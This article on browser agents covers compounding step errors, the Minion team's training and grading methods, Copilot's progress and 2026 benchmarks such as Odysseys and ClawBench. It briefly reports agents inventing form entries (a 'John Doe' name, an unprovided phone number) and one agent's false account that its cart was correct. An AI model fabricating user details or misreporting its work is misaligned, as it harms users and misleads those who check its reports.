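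The agent can also improve its odds by catching its own mistakes. If it detects 80% of its errors and retries each of those steps once, again with a 90% chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.972. It then completes about three in four ten-step tasks, although the model is no better at choosing actions.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
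| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 97.2% (90% plus recovery) | 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Real steps are not independent, which can help or hurt. A model that misreads an unusual calendar once will probably misread it again, so a retry is worth less than the formula assumes. But errors may also be concentrated in a few hard tasks, leaving the rest free of them. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long tasks on the live web and graded each task against a list of about six requirements. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met 69% of the requirements on average. It fully completed 44.5% of the tasks, compared with the roughly 10% expected if it had met or missed each requirement independently.

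Longer tasks still fail more often. *SentinelBench* (2026) cites an analysis by Ord in which the success rate fell exponentially as tasks got longer, as it would if every step carried the same risk of failure.

Graveley first tried to limit errors by keeping the system small. "Shrink the space down," he advised, meaning that the model should have fewer options and fewer chances to choose badly. This reduces the number of errors but doesn't fix any particular one, and several kept recurring in Minion.

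### "John Doe" and other recurring mistakes

When a form required a name and the user hadn't given one, early versions of Minion often typed "John Doe". This kind of mistake is dangerous because the website accepts the name and the agent carries on, so a traveller may not discover until they reach the hotel that the booking is under the wrong name.

The team's first fix was to add a short record of the user's details to the prompt, with the name marked "undefined". This explicit gap led the model to generate a request for the name. Graveley said such prompt tricks "worked for a while". The tricks also produced examples of the right behaviour, which the team could use for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of what its developers want.

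In some examples, the user had given a name in the chat and the model filled it in; in the rest, the name was missing and the model asked for it. A model trained only on the second kind might learn to ask for the name every time, even when the user had just typed it. The team wanted both kinds in as many different situations as possible, and corrected the output by hand where prompting didn't get it right. They also checked whether the model had filled any field with a value it could not have got from the conversation or the page.

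The team used evals, repeatable tests that measure how often a system does the right thing, to check whether a fix had worked. Graveley hoped that lessons about names would carry over to addresses and phone numbers, and said that "at some point it pops" and the model starts asking about missing information in general. But he never considered form-filling finished. When something new broke, the team added an eval, counted how often the problem occurred, and then tried a new prompt, new examples or a different mix of the existing ones.

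His interviewer found it odd that developers had to build a dataset to teach a model that it doesn't know something, since people seem to recognize their own ignorance without one. Graveley wasn't sure that they do. The method is laborious because the team had to discover each kind of fabrication before it could train the model to avoid it.

Newer models still invent entries. In *ClawBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday tasks such as purchases and applications. On a form for the charity Make-A-Wish, Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered a phone number that was not in the user's details, and the automated judge still passed the run.

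A second recurring mistake occurred when users asked for two things in one conversation. If a user booked a hotel and then asked for a flight, the model's input still contained the entire hotel discussion. Minion kept all of it because the software had no way to determine which parts would matter later. Graveley's team tried joining two randomly chosen tasks into one training example so that the model would learn to do both without mixing up their details.

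Random pairs don't teach the model what two tasks should share, though. A traveller's flight and hotel have the same destination and related dates, but the flight may leave a day before check-in. Graveley's answer was to have people carry out these combined errands so the model could learn from their examples what to pay attention to. He had no comparable answer for preferences that depend on circumstances. The right choice differs from person to person, so other people's examples are of limited use.

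### Training data and graders

Minion's human labellers, who produced and checked its training examples, did three jobs as the model improved. At first the team's best model suggested an action, the labeller answered yes or no, and the model kept generating until it got a yes. This wasted the labeller's knowledge, since they often knew the right action straight away. In the next version, the labeller could say what the model should have done, and it would try again with that hint. Eventually the labellers did the task themselves while the software recorded them, and a model that had seen enough examples filled in the reasoning behind each action.

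The team also trained Minion's model to reason about what to do next. Offline, where speed didn't matter, they had a language model answer a long list of questions about a page, such as whether it was the right one, whether anything looked unexpected and what the next logical step was. They kept the relevant answers and trained Minion's model to produce similar reasoning while it worked.

The tasks were harder to make realistic. A language model could easily write a detailed description of an errand for a labeller to carry out, but real users rarely know all the details in advance. The team therefore gave the description to a second model that played the user and gave out details only when asked. They tried giving these simulated users different biographies to make them less predictable. Graveley wanted one that would completely change its mind all the time, but he found that models weren't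 creative enough to imitate people. He blamed this partly on their training text, because what people publish "tends to make sense".

For training, Minion mostly used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of changes to a model instead of all its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Graveley said LoRA's results were worse than those of full fine-tuning, but it could save a small company time and money, and graphics processors had been hard to get.

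Graveley guessed that Minion had about 140,000 samples and used about 30,000 of them. Reviewers marked bad samples and sent them back to labellers with advice. The team then trained a model to review samples too and compared its judgements with the human ones. Graveley thought labellers' work was still good enough to be worth paying for, even though models were taking over part of it.

Minion graded single steps and also whole trajectories, meaning the full sequence of steps an agent takes on a task. Each grader can catch problems that the other misses. The step grader can approve twenty sensible clicks even though the agent is searching in the wrong city. The trajectory grader can approve a correct booking even though the agent made mistakes along the way that would be serious in another task. Other checkers looked for invented facts and bad reasoning.

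Later research supports grading tasks in parts. Jang and colleagues had a model judge each requirement of a task separately, and its verdict on whether the agent had fully succeeded matched human judgment on 93% of tasks. A judge that gave one verdict on the entire trajectory matched on 75%. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) split more than 300 computer tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and found that agents often clicked in the wrong place or took actions unrelated to the current subgoal, errors that a single pass-or-fail grade doesn't show.

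Graveley was most pleased that training data from Amazon improved Minion's performance on Etsy, eBay, Shopify and Flipkart, even though it had no training data from those sites. This supports his hunch that a browser agent can work on sites its developers have never studied. But he gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. All five are also for shopping, with similar product pages, carts and checkouts, so the result is only weak evidence that the training would help with a different kind of task, such as filling in a lawyer's contact form.

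Newer models' success also varies by type of site. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 62% of shopping tasks, 15% of travel tasks and none of the job applications. Each group had only 8 to 16 tasks, and some job sites block automated browsers, so the gaps reflect more than the model's ability to generalise.

### Why Graveley expected persistence to pay

Graveley's patience with bad results came from working on Copilot. His team there could evaluate the model automatically. They downloaded a random Python project from GitHub, found a passing test, deleted the body of a function and had the model write a replacement. Then they reran the test to see whether the new code worked.

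The first model OpenAI sent the Copilot team wrote a correct function 6–8% of the time, and the next one managed about 15%. By the time Copilot shipped, about twelve months after the team started, the rate had reached 60–70%. Graveley concluded that "you can always make it better", even when the work seems stuck at 15%.

But Copilot also improved because OpenAI supplied better models. Graveley's team wasn't fine-tuning models at that point; it was writing better prompts. Persistence helped partly because the team was still working on Copilot when the next model arrived. Someone who had given up at 15% would have missed that model, which is a good argument for patience but not for any particular way of spending the time.

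Copilot also had an easy way to check whether an answer was right. According to Buteau, Graveley said on No Priors that running code is a useful test of an AI-produced answer. Early on, the Copilot team generated about ten versions of a function and ran the test on each. If each attempt has a 7% chance of success, ten independent attempts include at least one success about half the time. A browser agent can't use this method to book a hotel, because it would have to make ten bookings and keep one.

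Developers can build something like Copilot's test for agents that use websites, but it takes far more work. Zhang and colleagues first had people complete all 153 tasks and identify the final request that would place the order or send the application. During each agent's run, their software saved the contents of that request and blocked it before it reached the website. Unlike a Python test, this method also needed a judge, a language model that compared the agent's run with the human one. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

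The agent's own account is a poor substitute. In one DoorDash run, Sonnet 4.6 concluded that both items in the cart were correct and went to checkout, but its request had no cart number, so DoorDash could not have processed the order.

Browser agents still improved roughly as Graveley expected. *WebVoyager* is a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 popular websites. According to *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026), an early agent using GPT-4 completed 44% of the tasks when it read pages as text and 59% when it also used images. A later system, Agent-E, reached 73%.

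### Browser agents in 2026

Batra's 97% for Navigator came from Online-Mind2Web, where most tasks involve finding information. Scores fall on tasks that take longer or require the agent to submit something.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results for OSWorld, a set of virtual-computer tasks that Epoch AI describes as simple but realistic. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate benchmark with much longer tasks, and Vellum gives Anthropic's results for it. The table compares both sets of results with Navigator's score and the two tests described above.

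| Benchmark | Tasks | Length | Grading | Best full-success score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 on live websites, mostly finding information | About 30–50 steps | Human judges | About 97% (Navigator) |
| OSWorld-Verified | 361 on a virtual computer | Limit of 100 steps for Claude Fable 5 | Program checks the result | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent); 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| OSWorld 2.0, August 2026 version | 108 across desktop and web software | Median of 1.6 hours for a skilled person | Weighted checkpoints | 41.7% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
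| Odysseys | 200 across several live websites | Limit of 100 steps | Model checks each requirement | 44.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ClawBench | 153 forms, purchases and bookings on live websites | Median of 64 tool calls in Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful runs | Model compares the run with a person's | 33.3% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

The last two rows are from April 2026, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since. But the newer OSWorld 2.0 result shows that long tasks are still difficult. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% when partly finished tasks counted and 41.7% when every checkpoint had to pass.

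Odysseys shows the effect of length most clearly. Opus 4.6 fully completed 98% of the easy tasks, 72% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones, which involve more steps and more websites. One hard task was to plan a trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with real game dates, transport and places to stay. Both leading models got stuck on the first stage of tasks like this.

Many of these failures don't look like Graveley's slop, though. Opus 4.6 hit the 100-step limit on 39% of tasks, often because it kept doing research and never wrote the document the user wanted. When Jang and colleagues raised the limit to 200 steps, it finished many more tasks. In the simple p^n model, extra steps only add chances to fail, but here they helped, so the agent must often have been on a workable path or able to get back to one. Even 100 steps cost $2.50 and took about half an hour, a long wait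 for someone who could do the errand themselves.

ClawBench is closer to what Minion was for. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs. Anti-bot systems stopped eight, and five got stuck at a login or sign-up page. Graveley didn't discuss either problem in the Chroma interview. In four runs the agent chose the wrong version of a product, and in three it got caught in a loop, including one on Airbnb where it took 1,204 actions before time ran out. Failed runs had a median of 120 tool calls, against 64 for successful ones, because the agent often kept repeating something that wasn't working.

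Another seven runs ended before the agent clicked the final button. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the agent had put the right kinds of products in the cart and was typing the street address when the run ended. The benchmark counts this as a failure, which is fair when the user has asked for a completed order. But Minion was supposed to stop and check with the user before paying, so it could have failed some of these tasks by working as Graveley intended.

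Of the obstacles Graveley described, page length has eased the most, followed by basic navigation. Willison compared using the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025 to watching a first-time computer user learn to use a mouse. Two months later, Anthropic's Chrome extension took under two minutes to find a setting he had lost track of in the dashboard of Cloudflare, an internet services company. Browser Use, which sells browser agents, reported in June 2026 that newer models made fewer small mistakes, such as clicking the wrong result or missing one condition. Such mistakes compound over a long task.

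Agents still struggle to turn the information they find into finished work. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), agents had to research a subject on the web and then produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Most completed almost none of the tasks, although the researchers had completed them all themselves. The best agent was Perplexity's Comet, running on Claude Opus 4.7.

The most recent evidence is from ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released on 24 November 2026. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first of twelve models, completing 62.5% of 100 errands such as reconciling expenses and booking venues. Across all models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one safety check. The errands mainly involve files and emails, so the result is better evidence about delegating everyday work than about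 operating websites.

Graveley's problem with missing information is harder to track with these scores. He had found that people don't describe a task in full when they ask for something, yet the instructions in Odysseys average 272 words. A high score on Odysseys therefore doesn't show whether an agent would ask for the dates if a traveller only said "book me a hotel". ShellBench is more realistic in this respect, since Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, describes its requests as short.
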